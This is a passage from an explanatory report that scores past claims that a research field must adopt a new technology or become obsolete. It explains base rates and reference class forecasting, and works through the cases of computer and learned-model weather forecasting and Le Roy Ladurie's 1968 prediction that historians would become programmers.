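# Claims that a research field must adopt a new technology or become obsolete: how often they came true

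## What these claims say and how they can be scored

In May 1968, the historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie wrote in a French magazine that the historian of tomorrow would be a programmer or would cease to exist. *The future of the historian* quotes the line in the original French.

An *adoption claim* is a published claim that a named field must adopt a named technology or lose standing, work or relevance. Aerodynamicists heard in the 1970s that computers would replace their wind tunnels, and scientists of all kinds now hear that they must adopt artificial intelligence (AI) or fall behind. People usually make such claims to get colleagues to act, and colleagues argue about them as advice. But they are also predictions, and many are old enough to check.

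An adoption claim has two halves. The *adoption half* is the prediction that the field will come to rely on the technology. The *penalty half* is the prediction that researchers, methods or fields that do not take it up will become obsolete. One half can come true without the other. For example, a laboratory may buy a widely recommended machine and find ten years later that rivals without one still publish in the same journals. Some claims also have a deadline, but many do not, and typically use a vague word such as "tomorrow" instead.

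A warning from 1953 shows the parts of such a claim, although it concerned businesses and so is not part of the record for research fields. W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist at Hughes Aircraft, told a meeting of fellow specialists that the first firm in each industry to computerise would "run rings around his competition". Worthington added that few businesses could safely give that firm a five-year lead. *We Have Never Been Digital*, a column in Communications of the ACM, recounts that no American company had yet used a computer for administrative work. Hundreds soon did, and the results almost always disappointed them. The machines needed more staff, took longer to get running and were less flexible than buyers had expected. On that account, the adoption part of the claim came true quickly, but early adopters gained little of the advantage that was supposed to ruin their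 competitors.

Worthington soon left Hughes to work as a consultant on computerisation. A financial interest doesn't make a prediction false, but it is a reason to judge the prediction by its outcome rather than by the claimant's sincerity. According to the column, excited talk about a computer revolution also helped computers spread through American offices. If enough people believe that they must adopt something, they adopt it. So when the adoption half of a claim comes true, the claimant may have foreseen the change, helped to cause it, or both.

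The word "obsolete" is harder to score than the deadline, because it can apply to a researcher who lacks the skill, an older method, or a whole field. In an invented example, a soil scientist writes in 1985 that soil science must adopt core scanners within ten years or become obsolete. These machines read the composition of a soil sample automatically. By 1995 nearly every important soil study relies on scanner data, and journals no longer print surveys made by the older method of rubbing damp soil between the fingers to judge its texture. Most soil scientists, however, have never learned to run a scanner. They send their samples to a service laboratory, and universities still hire them. A few institutes ignored the scanners, moved into the study of soil microbes, and kept their budgets.

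If the author meant that the old method would die, the claim was right and on time. If the author meant that soil scientists without the skill would lose their jobs, it was half right, because the field adopted the scanner but the unskilled kept working. The third reading, that soil science as a whole would wither unless it adopted scanners, is the hardest to judge because most of the field did adopt them, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The closest evidence comes from the handful of institutes that went without scanners and did well enough, which again suggests the claim was half right. Since the same sentence and the same facts can be scored differently under each reading, a claimant who can choose the reading afterwards will rarely have to admit a mistake.

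### Reference classes and base rates

New claims of this kind keep appearing, and scoring old ones helps forecast whether they will come true. A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to inform a forecast about it. A *base rate* is the share of cases in that class that turned out a given way. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate of failure is 30%, which is a sensible first guess at the next restaurant's chance of failing when nothing else is known about it.

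The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came across the idea while planning a school textbook in Israel in the 1970s. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking the team how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox had already known this but had still given an estimate in line with everyone else's. The team carried on, and the book appeared eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this one case a fluke and argues for the method on general grounds.

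In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished *singular* information, about the case at hand, from *distributional* or base-rate information, about how similar cases came out. People favor singular information even when it is scant. Kahneman and Tversky called this an internal approach to prediction and recommended an external one. These approaches later became known as the "inside view" and the "outside view".

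Their procedure does not discard what an expert knows about the particular case. It limits how far that knowledge may pull the forecast away from the average of the class:

forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what then happened, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The publisher believes they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky roughly estimate ρ by doubling this proportion and subtracting one, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If the publisher's past predictions had shown no correlation with sales, ρ would be 0 and the forecast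 would be 4,000, however good the manuscript seemed.

An expert may object that such forecasts stay close to the average and will hardly ever identify an exceptional case. Kahneman and Tversky agree, but reply that a fallible forecaster who tries to identify the few exceptions will also mistake many ordinary cases for exceptions. They argue that in most situations the harm from these mistakes outweighs the benefit of catching the exceptions.

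The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg made the external approach a routine administrative procedure called *reference class forecasting*. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes three steps: choose a class of comparable past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. For British roads, the class held 172 completed projects, and 80% of them had overrun their budgets by no more than 32%. Planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget on a £100 million motorway would therefore need to set aside £132 million. The first recorded use of the method was in October 2004, when consultants reviewed plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated its cost at about £320 million, including a margin for optimism. The consultants used figures from past rail projects and calculated that an 80% chance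 of staying within budget would require £400 million.

A good reference class is much harder to find for adoption claims than for roads. Flyvbjerg concedes that this is a problem for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a method built on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. A broad class has more cases, but they may have little to do with the new one, and narrowing the class to comparable cases may leave only two or three. The class of all predictions about technology is too broad to be very informative about AI in biology, while the class of claims about AI in biology has almost no finished cases.

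Kahneman and Tversky suggest getting around part of this difficulty by forecasting a different quantity. The costs of two unrelated inventions are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget can be compared, because overruns reflect how realistically people plan. Adoption claims can be treated the same way. Punch cards and neural networks have little in common as machines, but we can compare predictions that a field must adopt one of them or decline by checking whether the field had done so after ten years. A base rate for adoption claims is therefore evidence about how well people judge such matters, and only indirectly about what any machine can do.

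Enthusiasts for a new technology often reply that this one is different in kind, so past cases are no guide. The historian Gabrielle Hecht calls such language "rupture talk". As the Communications of the ACM column points out, people spoke in the same way about telegraphy, electric power, air travel and space flight. Enthusiasts may still be right about the next technology, but their saying that it breaks with history is weak evidence that it does, because people have said the same of so many earlier inventions. Anyone who wants to set the base rate aside needs to identify a particular difference between the new case and the old ones, and explain why it would change the outcome.

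### The scoring rule

A base rate is unreliable if the scoring is loose, because loose scoring can produce nearly any number. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often repeat that 86% of his predictions came true. That figure comes from 147 predictions, of which 115 were marked correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The programmer Dan Luu regraded the list that an article had cited in support of the figure and got 7%. Counting those 12 as wrong would lower the 86% only to 78%, so most of the gap must come from how generously each grader read the wording of the predictions.

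Vague wording gives graders that freedom. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes well-known pundits who have learned to sound daring while leaving out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so that nobody can assess their accuracy afterwards. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 forecasts from around the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. They excluded publications with no clear target year, including one from 1992 that they thought prescient, and statements as vague as "growing role of information".

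This report includes a claim if it is dated and in print, its author is a named person or body, and a reader can tell from it which field, technology and penalty the author meant. Where the author only implied the penalty, the verdict includes a note to that effect. A claim without a deadline is given ten years to come true, because requiring a deadline would exclude Le Roy Ladurie's claim and probably many of the best-known ones.

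The ten-year deadline is a convention, though it has some support. In a 2013 study reviewed by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% at longer ones. They also allowed a margin of 30% of the horizon on either side, which would give a ten-year forecast until year thirteen. This report allows no such margin, so a claim that came true in year eleven missed its deadline.

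These claims make two predictions: that a field will adopt the technology, and that researchers who don't will become obsolete. The first is true when most of the field's leading work depends on the technology. A chemist's work depends on computational chemistry if the results come from a simulation, but not if the chemist only uses a laptop to type them up. The second is true when researchers who work without the technology can no longer get published, hired or funded. It isn't enough for the old methods to be unfashionable or embarrassing, or for young researchers to feel that they are finished.

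| Verdict | Adoption half | Penalty half |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True by the deadline | True by the deadline |
| Early | True by December 2026 | True by December 2026, with one or both halves late |
| Half right | True | Not true |
| Wrong | Not true | Not true |

Each claim gets one verdict at ten years and another in December 2026, so a claim can be wrong at the first date and early at the second. For the ten-year verdict, the last two rows describe the situation at that point. If the author set a deadline, it replaces the ten-year limit that separates right from early, and a claim whose deadline falls after December 2026 gets no verdict. "Early" is a generous label because it has no outer limit. A prediction that took forty years to come true gets the same label as one that took twelve, so the dates matter as much as the label.

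The table has no row for a penalty without adoption. If journals reject all work done without a technology, everything they publish uses it, so a penalty implies adoption unless the field has died out. But a field can adopt a technology and still accept work done without it, so the claims can come true at most as often as their predictions of adoption, and perhaps far less often.

"Half right" also has a precedent in Kott and Perconti, who gave partial credit on a scale from "not true at all" to "entirely true" because a device that performs one of two predicted functions is hardly a complete failure. Four to ten experts judged each of their forecasts independently. No such panel judged the cases in the following sections, and a reader who weighs the evidence differently may reasonably move a case by one row.

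The four verdicts also ignore difficulty. They treat an adoption claim about a machine that half the field already owned the same as one about a prototype, although the first was more likely to come true. Arb Research, a consultancy, did rate difficulty when it scored the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something that no existing trend suggested. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, Holden Karnofsky's essay on the results, reports that about half of Isaac Asimov's predictions were right and nearer 35% of Robert Heinlein's, and judges many of Heinlein's correct predictions too obvious to be impressive.

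Karnofsky chose those writers because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation that doesn't depend on whether their forecasts came true. The adoption claims in the following sections were chosen because good documents about them survive, and the people who chose them knew how they had turned out, which could have influenced the selection. Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts asked about past predictions tend to recall the surprises and memorable successes. The documents probably overrepresent the same cases, since people write anniversary articles about predictions that proved spectacularly right or wrong but not about those that slowly ceased to matter. Any percentage calculated from these cases therefore describes only a hand-picked set, and the rate among all published adoption claims could be quite different.

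## Weather forecasters and numerical prediction

Weather forecasting is a good field for testing the claim that a field must adopt a new technology or become obsolete, because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather a day or two later. The American weather service has scored the accuracy of its forecasts since 1948, before the first computer forecast. Researchers can use these scores to measure how good computer forecasts became and how much human forecasters still improved them.

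Before computers, a forecaster plotted observations on a map, drew lines through points of equal pressure, and judged from experience where the storms would go. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) calls this more an art than a science. In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed measuring the present state of the atmosphere and calculating its future state from the laws of physics. Seven physical equations link the seven quantities that describe the state of the atmosphere: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the wind in three directions.

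### How a numerical forecast works

Nobody can solve those equations exactly. *Numerical weather prediction* gets an approximate answer by replacing the continuous atmosphere with a grid of points. Observations supply a starting value for each quantity at each point. The computer then works out from the differences between neighboring points how fast each quantity is changing, and moves the whole grid a few minutes forward. In a simple scheme that Shuman (1979), in *Weather Prediction*, sets out, the rule for the wind speed u at one point is

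u(next step) = u(previous step) + 2Δt × (rate of change of u now)

where Δt is the length of a step. The 2 is there because the previous and next steps are two steps apart. The computer repeats this until it reaches tomorrow.

The time steps have to be short, because errors grow exponentially and ruin the forecast if a disturbance can travel further than the distance between two grid points in a single step. The condition is Δt < Δ/c, where Δ is the spacing of the points and c is the speed of the fastest signal. In the early American model, the points were as little as 150 km apart and c was at most about 240 meters per second, which allowed a step of just over ten minutes, and the programmers used ten. A one-day forecast therefore required 144 steps at each of some 4,000 points, or about 60 million machine instructions, and ran for 45 to 60 minutes on an IBM 701. Halving the spacing would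 have quadrupled the number of points and doubled the number of steps, for eight times the work. Shuman stresses that better forecasts therefore had to wait for faster computers.

### Richardson's failure and the ENIAC

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried numerical prediction by hand and published the result in 1922. He calculated that the pressure at a point in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal sea-level pressure, but the actual pressure had hardly changed.

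Richardson blamed errors in the starting winds. Lynch later tested this by programming a computer to apply Richardson's method to the same data, and again got a pressure change of 145 hectopascals. When Lynch filtered the starting data to balance the winds and pressures, the computed change fell to less than one hectopascal. The unbalanced data had set off large, fast waves that were not in the real atmosphere. Richardson's method was basically sound, but readers in 1922 saw an enormous amount of arithmetic and one absurd answer, and few tried to follow it up. Richardson called computing faster than the weather advances "a dream".

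The mathematician John von Neumann revived the idea when electronic computers came within reach. On January 9, 1946, von Neumann and the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin presented a plan for computer forecasting to the chief of the US Weather Bureau, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *When was the use of computers for weather prediction first considered?* (2021) recounts. The meteorologist Jule Charney soon took charge of a research group at Princeton. Charney simplified the equations so that the fast waves could not arise at all. The simplest version treats the atmosphere as a single layer and has one equation:

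d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ (zeta) is the spin of a parcel of air relative to the ground, and f is the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation. Their sum stays constant as the air moves. In the northern hemisphere f increases toward the pole, so ζ must decrease in air that drifts north, and this produces the large waves that steer storms.

In 1950 Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and von Neumann ran this equation on the ENIAC, an early electronic computer in Maryland. They made four one-day forecasts, each of which took about a day to compute. The team judged the results by eye, as Lynch notes in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, and found the broad wind pattern reasonably close to what had happened. Few people had expected useful numbers from such a crude equation. But these forecasts were for days already past, and Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, date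 the first real-time forecasts to Stockholm in 1954.

### What advocates promised and forecasters feared

The advocates mostly promised better meteorology. According to Harper's *Will meteorologists lose their jobs?* (2009), theorists such as Charney and Carl-Gustaf Rossby hoped that computing would speed up their own research, while officials at the Weather Bureau and in the armed forces wanted objective charts to send to their scattered forecasting teams. Working forecasters worried that the "electronic brains" would leave fewer openings for meteorologists, or let a bureau short of money cut jobs. The worry was common enough that Joseph Smagorinsky of the Weather Bureau responded to it in a radio interview. Harper thinks forecasters resisted using the computed charts partly because of this worry and partly because they distrusted the charts' quality.

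*Man's Milieu*, Time's December 1956 profile of Rossby, contains the nearest thing to a published adoption claim. George Cressman, who ran the American computing unit, told the magazine that the computer forecast high-altitude winds well but was not yet very good at forecasting the weather on the ground. Time added that all authorities wanted people to judge the method by its capacity to improve. It called old-style forecasting partly a subjective art and said that a computer would always produce the same result from the same figures.

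That passage predicts adoption fairly plainly, but it only implies the penalty, that forecasters who worked by chart and experience would lose their jobs. Forecasters understandably inferred this, since a machine that keeps improving at their task would seem to leave them less and less to do. Their fear also differed from the usual warning to late adopters, because a forecaster who welcomed the computer could lose a job to it just as easily as one who ignored it.

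### From bad forecasts to better ones

Cressman had reason to be modest, since a history by the government's Environmental Modeling Center calls the first operational computer forecasts in the United States "very disappointing". *The decade the forecast got good* (2026) dates the first of them to May 6, 1955. They ran on an IBM 701, whose memory failed about every half hour. The model had three layers and relied on an approximation that breaks down near the equator, and the resulting errors spread into the rest of the map.

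This came as a surprise because an earlier trial had gone well. The Princeton group had used models with two and three layers to reproduce a severe storm of November 1950, and they seemed to have solved the main problem of forecasting. But they had tuned the models to fit that known storm, which is far easier than forecasting tomorrow's weather, and Lynch judges the success to have been something of a fluke. In daily use the multi-layer models did consistently worse than the single-layer equation, which the American service was using by 1958.

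Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, recalls "wise old forecasters" of the late 1950s who said that computers would never produce a decent forecast. From 1958, computed charts reached forecasters at the national center in time to be useful, and the charts they issued improved dramatically. In 1966 the center introduced a six-layer model whose equations were much closer to Richardson's full set. Lynch reports that errors immediately fell by about five points on a standard scale, a tenth of the distance between a worthless forecast (70) and a nearly perfect one (20). Shuman found that by the late 1970s the skill of the center's guidance had doubled since before computers.

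Britain's Met Office thought single-layer models inadequate and never used them for forecasting. This is partly why it had no operational model until the end of 1965, a decade after the Americans. It survived the delay, and in 1972 it introduced a ten-layer model that produced its first useful computed forecasts of rain.

Forecasts have continued to improve steadily. Bauer and colleagues found that the useful range of forecasts between three and ten days ahead had grown by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. American scores fit this rate, since 72-hour forecasts took 15 years to become as good as 36-hour forecasts had been. By 2015 the leading models were solving their equations at about half a billion points at each time step.

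Faster computers account for only part of this. Bauer and colleagues attribute much of it to better treatment of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds, and to better estimates of the starting state. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere were long worse than northern ones, but caught up after 1999, when forecasting centers learned to make full use of satellite data. A third advance was the *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts soon diverge, forecasters know not to rely heavily on any one of them.

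The part of the 1956 claim about adoption had come true ten years later. By the end of 1966, American, British and German services all ran computer models, and the main American charts depended on them. The models still could not do a good deal. Benjamin, Brown and colleagues, in *100 Years of Progress in Forecasting and NWP Applications*, note that forecasters of this period relied on the computer for changes high in the atmosphere but had to infer surface weather and rainfall themselves.

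### What people still added

That division of labor kept forecasters employed. In 1979 most of the national center's output still went to local forecasters rather than to the public, although more than 85% of its roughly 500 daily charts were fully automatic. In the 1970s forecasters also improved significantly on the computer's forecasts by adding details that its coarse grids left out, such as mountains, coasts and small storms, according to the University of Utah's *The Role of the Weather Forecaster*.

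Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, estimated in 1977 that computer guidance had started out worse than unaided forecasters but had overtaken them by 10–20%, and that forecasters who worked with the guidance beat it by roughly another 10%. These rough figures come from a graph that Snellman labeled qualitative. Firmer figures exist for airports, where from March to September 1976 forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for the automatic forecasts. The two sets of forecasts scored about equally under the weather service's official method, even though low cloud matters a great deal to pilots.

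Snellman worried most that this advantage would disappear through disuse. A forecaster could now come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using any meteorology. Snellman called this habit "meteorological cancer". The incentives encouraged it, because managers usually criticized forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. Snellman also doubted that people who accepted the guidance every day could perform well in an emergency, and compared them to athletes who play important games without practicing.

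The evidence that forecasters' skill was already declining was weak. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly worse over six years and then recovered, and Snellman conceded that this could have other explanations. A program in the western region provided better evidence. From December 1975, the region's headquarters ranked local offices every week by how far their rain forecasts beat the automatic ones. That winter the offices issued the best rain forecasts in the region's history, and their lead over the computer grew for the later forecast periods, where it had been shrinking. This suggests that some of the earlier decline had come from a lack of motivation, although the result covers only one winter and Snellman openly wanted to promote the forecaster's role.

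Something similar happened in Canada 25 years later. Purcell writes that a forecasting center with an office in Winnipeg automated its extended forecasts in 2001, mainly because of its workload. Complaints increased, especially from meteorologists who were sure they could do better. The office began checking its public forecasts in detail, and the forecasts improved considerably as staff revived older short-range techniques and learned from their scores.

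Later figures show that forecasters still beat the raw models but no longer beat the best automatic products. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey, Brill and colleagues, 2014) examined about two decades of forecasts from the US center that issues national rain outlooks. For heavy rain one day ahead, its forecasters beat the two main American models by 20–40% and the leading European model by 5–15%. They did not beat the best ensemble forecasts after a computer had corrected those for known biases. A 2014 essay, *new thoughts on human machine mix*, describes the forecaster's role as filling gaps left by the models and observes that the models keep closing those gaps.

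Many forecasters have kept their jobs but do different work. Benjamin and colleagues describe a gradual shift since 1985 from adjusting the model's output to explaining it to the people who have to act on it, such as emergency managers. Measures of forecast skill don't include this contribution. They also don't reliably show what happens to employment, because a weather service can cut posts that improve its forecasts or keep posts that don't.

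On this evidence the 1956 claim, with its penalty marked as implied, was half right after ten years and is still half right in December 2026. Forecasting came to depend on computers, but forecasters used them and were not replaced. If the claim were dated from von Neumann's proposal of January 1946, it would be wrong at ten years, since the computed charts were still of little use to forecasters in early 1956. If the penalty was meant only for forecasters who refused to look at a computed chart, "early" would be the fairer verdict for 2026. Snellman's estimates already put unaided forecasters behind the machine in 1977, and a national weather service today would be unlikely to employ someone who ignored its models for forecasts several days ahead.

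### Models that learn from past weather

Since about 2022, physical models have competed with learned weather models, which contain no equations of motion. A learned model is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on decades of past weather, adjusting the numbers until it can use the weather map for one moment to predict the map a few hours later.

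*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Willson and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses each prediction as input for the next until it reaches ten days. It was more accurate than the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialized processor.

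Weather services adopted such models much faster than their predecessors had adopted the computer. In February 2025 ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service alongside its physical model. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather service introduced a model based on GraphCast in December 2025. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the physical model at longer range, but predicted their intensity worse. Learned models often underestimate peaks because a network trained to keep its average error small tends to smooth out sharp features whose position it cannot predict.

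Few experts seem to have predicted this. In 2019, Benjamin and colleagues expected that over the next 30 years AI would help people make decisions and tailor forecasts to particular users, while the forecasts themselves would come from physical models with ever finer grids.

Learned models still depend on physical ones in two ways. They train largely on *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physical model fills the gaps between old observations. GraphCast and AIFS also need a complete map of the present atmosphere to start from. Forecasting centers make that map by combining new observations with a short forecast from a physical model, a procedure that Bauer and colleagues describe. Some researchers are trying to remove the second dependence. Aardvark Weather, published in 2025 by a team led from Cambridge, starts from raw observations, but its developers still trained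 it on reanalysis.

It is too early to judge the claim that weather services must adopt learned models or fall behind. Even a version made when GraphCast appeared would not reach its ten-year mark until 2033. The predicted adoption is already under way at large centers. This time the scientists who build physical models have the most exposed jobs, but a weather service that dismissed them today would lose the starting maps that its learned models need.

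## Historians and computer programming

Advocates of computing in history had to rely on argument and the example of a few early projects, because historians cannot test a new method the way weather forecasters can, by comparing its predictions with the next day's weather.

Le Roy Ladurie made this argument in "The historian and the computer", published in the magazine Le Nouvel Observateur on May 8, 1968. According to *The future of the historian*, he surveyed promising research from the age of mainframes and punched cards, including work at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, where researchers were using computers to reconstruct the population of Florence from the *catasto*, a tax survey of 1427. He wrote that the young people doing such work were as comfortable with computing as fish in water. French historians then had a leading reputation, mostly thanks to the group around the journal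 *Annales*, to which Le Roy Ladurie belonged. He warned that they could lose it to the Americans, and ended by predicting that the historian of tomorrow would be a programmer or would no longer exist ("l'historien de demain sera programmeur ou il ne sera plus").

Le Roy Ladurie had used these methods in his 1966 thesis on the peasants of Languedoc, which Clavert's *L'histoire et le numérique* (2014) counts among the pioneering uses of computers in French history. The Florentine project was weaker evidence of an American lead than the article implied, because David Herlihy in Madison and Christiane Klapisch-Zuber in Paris ran it together. Lejeune's *Médiévistes et ordinateurs* (2021) treats it as one of two major computing projects by French medievalists.

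### What quantitative historians did

In *quantitative history*, historians draw conclusions from counts of many similar records, whereas earlier historians mostly interpreted a few documents closely. Researchers decide which facts to take from each record, give every possible answer a code number, and enter the codes on cards or tape that a machine can sort and count. The method is older than the electronic computer. Schmidt recounts in *Two Volumes* that William Murray's study of farm mortgages in one Iowa county, published in 1933, used 25,993 punched cards.

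Its main attraction was that tax rolls and recruitment lists include people who left no letters or diaries. Clavert describes the change as a move from the history of battles to the history of soldiers. The Florentine team could estimate the average age at marriage in three different ways, calculate correlations between variables, and have a computer draw maps of the results. The study ran from 1966 to 1978.

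Some historians objected from the start. In 1962 Carl Bridenbaugh, then president of the American Historical Association, called quantification a "bitch-goddess" and the methods of social science dehumanizing. The serious objection behind the insult was that history should show people as individuals whenever it can. Schmidt recalls a graduate class that worked through statistical studies of how ethnic groups voted before the American Civil War. The studies seemed to explain much about voting patterns, but the teacher pointed out that none could explain why any single person had voted as they did.

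The best-known work of this kind is *Time on the Cross*, a 1974 study of American slavery by the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. It belongs to *cliometrics*, which applies economic theory and statistics to the past. One of its main questions was how productive slave plantations had been. Comparing harvests alone would not answer this, because a plantation might grow more simply by using more land or more people. Fogel and Engerman therefore divided output by a combined measure of everything that went into it:

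efficiency = output / (labor^a × land^b × capital^c)

The exponents a, b and c add up to one and weight each input by its share of the cost. If two farms use the same labor, land and equipment, and one grows crops worth $1,350 and the other $1,000, the first is 35% more efficient. Fogel and Engerman calculated that southern slave farms had this advantage over northern family farms. They also argued that slavery had been profitable and that the material conditions of enslaved people had been better than most historians believed.

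Critics attacked both Fogel and Engerman's numbers and the conclusions they drew from them. The economic historian Gavin Wright objected that the figures came from a census that recorded an exceptionally good cotton crop at a time of strong demand, so some of the measured advantage reflected the cotton market rather than how plantations worked. A high efficiency score is also compatible with brutality, because an overseer can use force to get more output from the same number of workers.

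The most notorious figure was that enslaved people were whipped 0.7 times a year on average, which the book implied was not especially high. It came from the diary of one Louisiana planter. The historian Herbert Gutman restated the same evidence as a public whipping more than once a week. The two statements are compatible, because on a plantation with 100 people, an average of 0.7 a year means 70 whippings, or about one every five days. But everyone on the plantation lived with the threat, which a per-person average does not show, so a more powerful computer could not have answered Gutman's objection.

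Fogel and Engerman had put their story in one volume and their methods in another, and the historian Thomas Haskell accused them of hiding weak evidence behind an appearance of scientific exactness. Even so, the book won the Bancroft Prize, a major award in American history writing, and contributed to Fogel's 1993 Nobel Prize in economics. Schmidt cites the economist Trevon Logan, who says that Fogel and Engerman returned to the efficiency calculation after the first criticisms, defended it point by point, and probably convinced most economists in the field. Logan adds that, as a result of this success, economic historians became too concerned with efficiency and understood too little about race. Many historians, meanwhile, remembered the 0.7 and concluded that they should avoid such methods.

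### The rise and fall of counting

*The Revival of Quantification* (Ruggles, 2021) identifies three waves of quantitative work in American history writing, based on the percentage of articles with statistical tables or graphs. The first began early in the twentieth century and disappeared in the 1940s and 1950s. The second lasted from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the third began in the 2010s. The start of the third wave is hard to date exactly. Johnson's summary of the lecture behind the article, also titled *The Revival of Quantification*, puts it at 2005.

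This measure shows how often historians counted things, whereas Le Roy Ladurie predicted that they would write programs. A historian can make a table without a computer, or write a program that produces no tables, such as one for a searchable edition of old letters. The first wave of counting was almost entirely over before electronic computers existed, so a rise in the number of tables is weak evidence of a rise in programming. Lejeune similarly had difficulty separating the effects of computers from those of a much older turn toward mathematics.

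Quantitative methods spread quickly in leading history journals in the 1960s and declined sharply after the mid-1980s. Ruggles and Magnuson (2019), in *The History of Quantification in History*, tested whether the decline only reflected editors' loss of interest. They examined the Journal of Interdisciplinary History, which kept the same editors for almost fifty years and did not try to change its editorial policy. Its quantitative submissions from historians based in the United States still fell dramatically. The recent revival has been strongest among historians working outside the United States. The decline therefore seems to have come mostly from what American historians chose to write, although these historians may also have been anticipating what hiring committees and other journals wanted.

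Historians most often attribute the change to the *cultural turn*, a shift of interest from wages, votes and births toward language, belief and meaning. Coclanis and Jarausch (2015), in *Quantification in History*, write that quantitative approaches seemed about to revolutionize the field in the 1970s and early 1980s, but then lost ground to methods that historians borrowed from anthropology and literature. This explanation fits the dates well. It also fits the behavior of the journal's contributors, since tables are of little use for studying what a ritual meant to its participants.

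A second explanation is that the work was expensive and made historians dependent on assistants and technicians. Lawrence Stone complained in 1979 that the most lavishly funded projects, with large paid research teams, had been the most disappointing. Navickas, in *the historian will be a programmer or he will be nothing*, points to similar complaints about digital history in the 2010s, and describes how the sociologist Charles Tilly's team coded some 8,000 British protest meetings by hand from old newspapers. Cost probably did discourage imitators in the 1970s. It explains the later fall less convincingly, because personal computers and spreadsheets were making the work much cheaper just as historians gave it up. Clavert notes that calculations once done laboriously with card files became easy in the 1980s, but that the expected turn to computing did not follow.

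The third explanation is that much of the quantitative work on history moved to other departments. Cliometrics had always had more economists than historians, and it moved further into economics after the quarrel over *Time on the Cross*. Margo (2018) describes how new economic historians now learn to write for economics journals and look for jobs as economists. According to Johnson's summary, sociologists, political scientists and demographers also used historical data at a rapidly increasing rate from the 1970s. This shift accounts for some of the decline in tables in history journals, but it doesn't explain why historians who stayed in history departments stopped using quantitative methods.

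Schmidt compares two papers that show how far apart the groups now are. In 2017 three economists analyzed about a million votes by American appeals judges and 300,000 of their written opinions to test whether seminars in law and economics had changed how judges ruled. Two years later, the leading American history journal published a data-based study of Irish immigrants' bank records in New York. The only software it mentions is Microsoft Excel, and the only statistical method it uses is a single correlation coefficient. Its main achievement was linking bank and census records so that readers could follow individual immigrants. Schmidt thinks this is a better use of historians' abilities than statistics, which social scientists already do at a level history students could hardly reach in graduate school.

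Le Roy Ladurie was therefore wrong that historians who ignored computing would become obsolete. They kept their departments, and many of the people who did the most advanced computational work on the past had careers in other fields.

### Le Roy Ladurie's own career

Le Roy Ladurie continued to use statistics for a few years. A bibliography by the French national library, BnF (2023), lists a 1972 study of French army recruits from 1819 to 1826, for which he co-wrote the statistical part. But the book that made him famous, *Montaillou* (1975), is a narrative study of one medieval village in the Pyrenees. The London Review of Books' *Sous la plage les archives* explains that the book drew on the interrogations of a bishop, Jacques Fournier, who was trying to root out heresy and in the process recorded everything from beliefs about contraception to the social importance of delousing. Le Roy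 Ladurie needed to read those records closely, but he didn't need a computer program. One career proves little about a profession, but his success without programming, only seven years after he made the claim, is awkward for it.

Le Roy Ladurie ran the national library from 1987 to 1994, and BnF's *Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie* (2023) dates the computerization of the library's catalog to this period. Historians could then search by computer without knowing how to program.

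### Was the claim only early?

Defenders of the claim say that it came true later, in a form nobody could have described in 1968. *The future of the historian* calls it a prophecy that proved "very true", because historians now search huge collections of digitized text and need people trained in digital methods. Lamassé and Rygiel (2013), in *Nouvelles frontières de l’historien*, go further, stating that no scholarly work is now done without computers and networks. On this view, "programmer" was the closest available word for someone who used a computer, since in 1968 a historian who wanted a calculation had to write a program or find someone who would.

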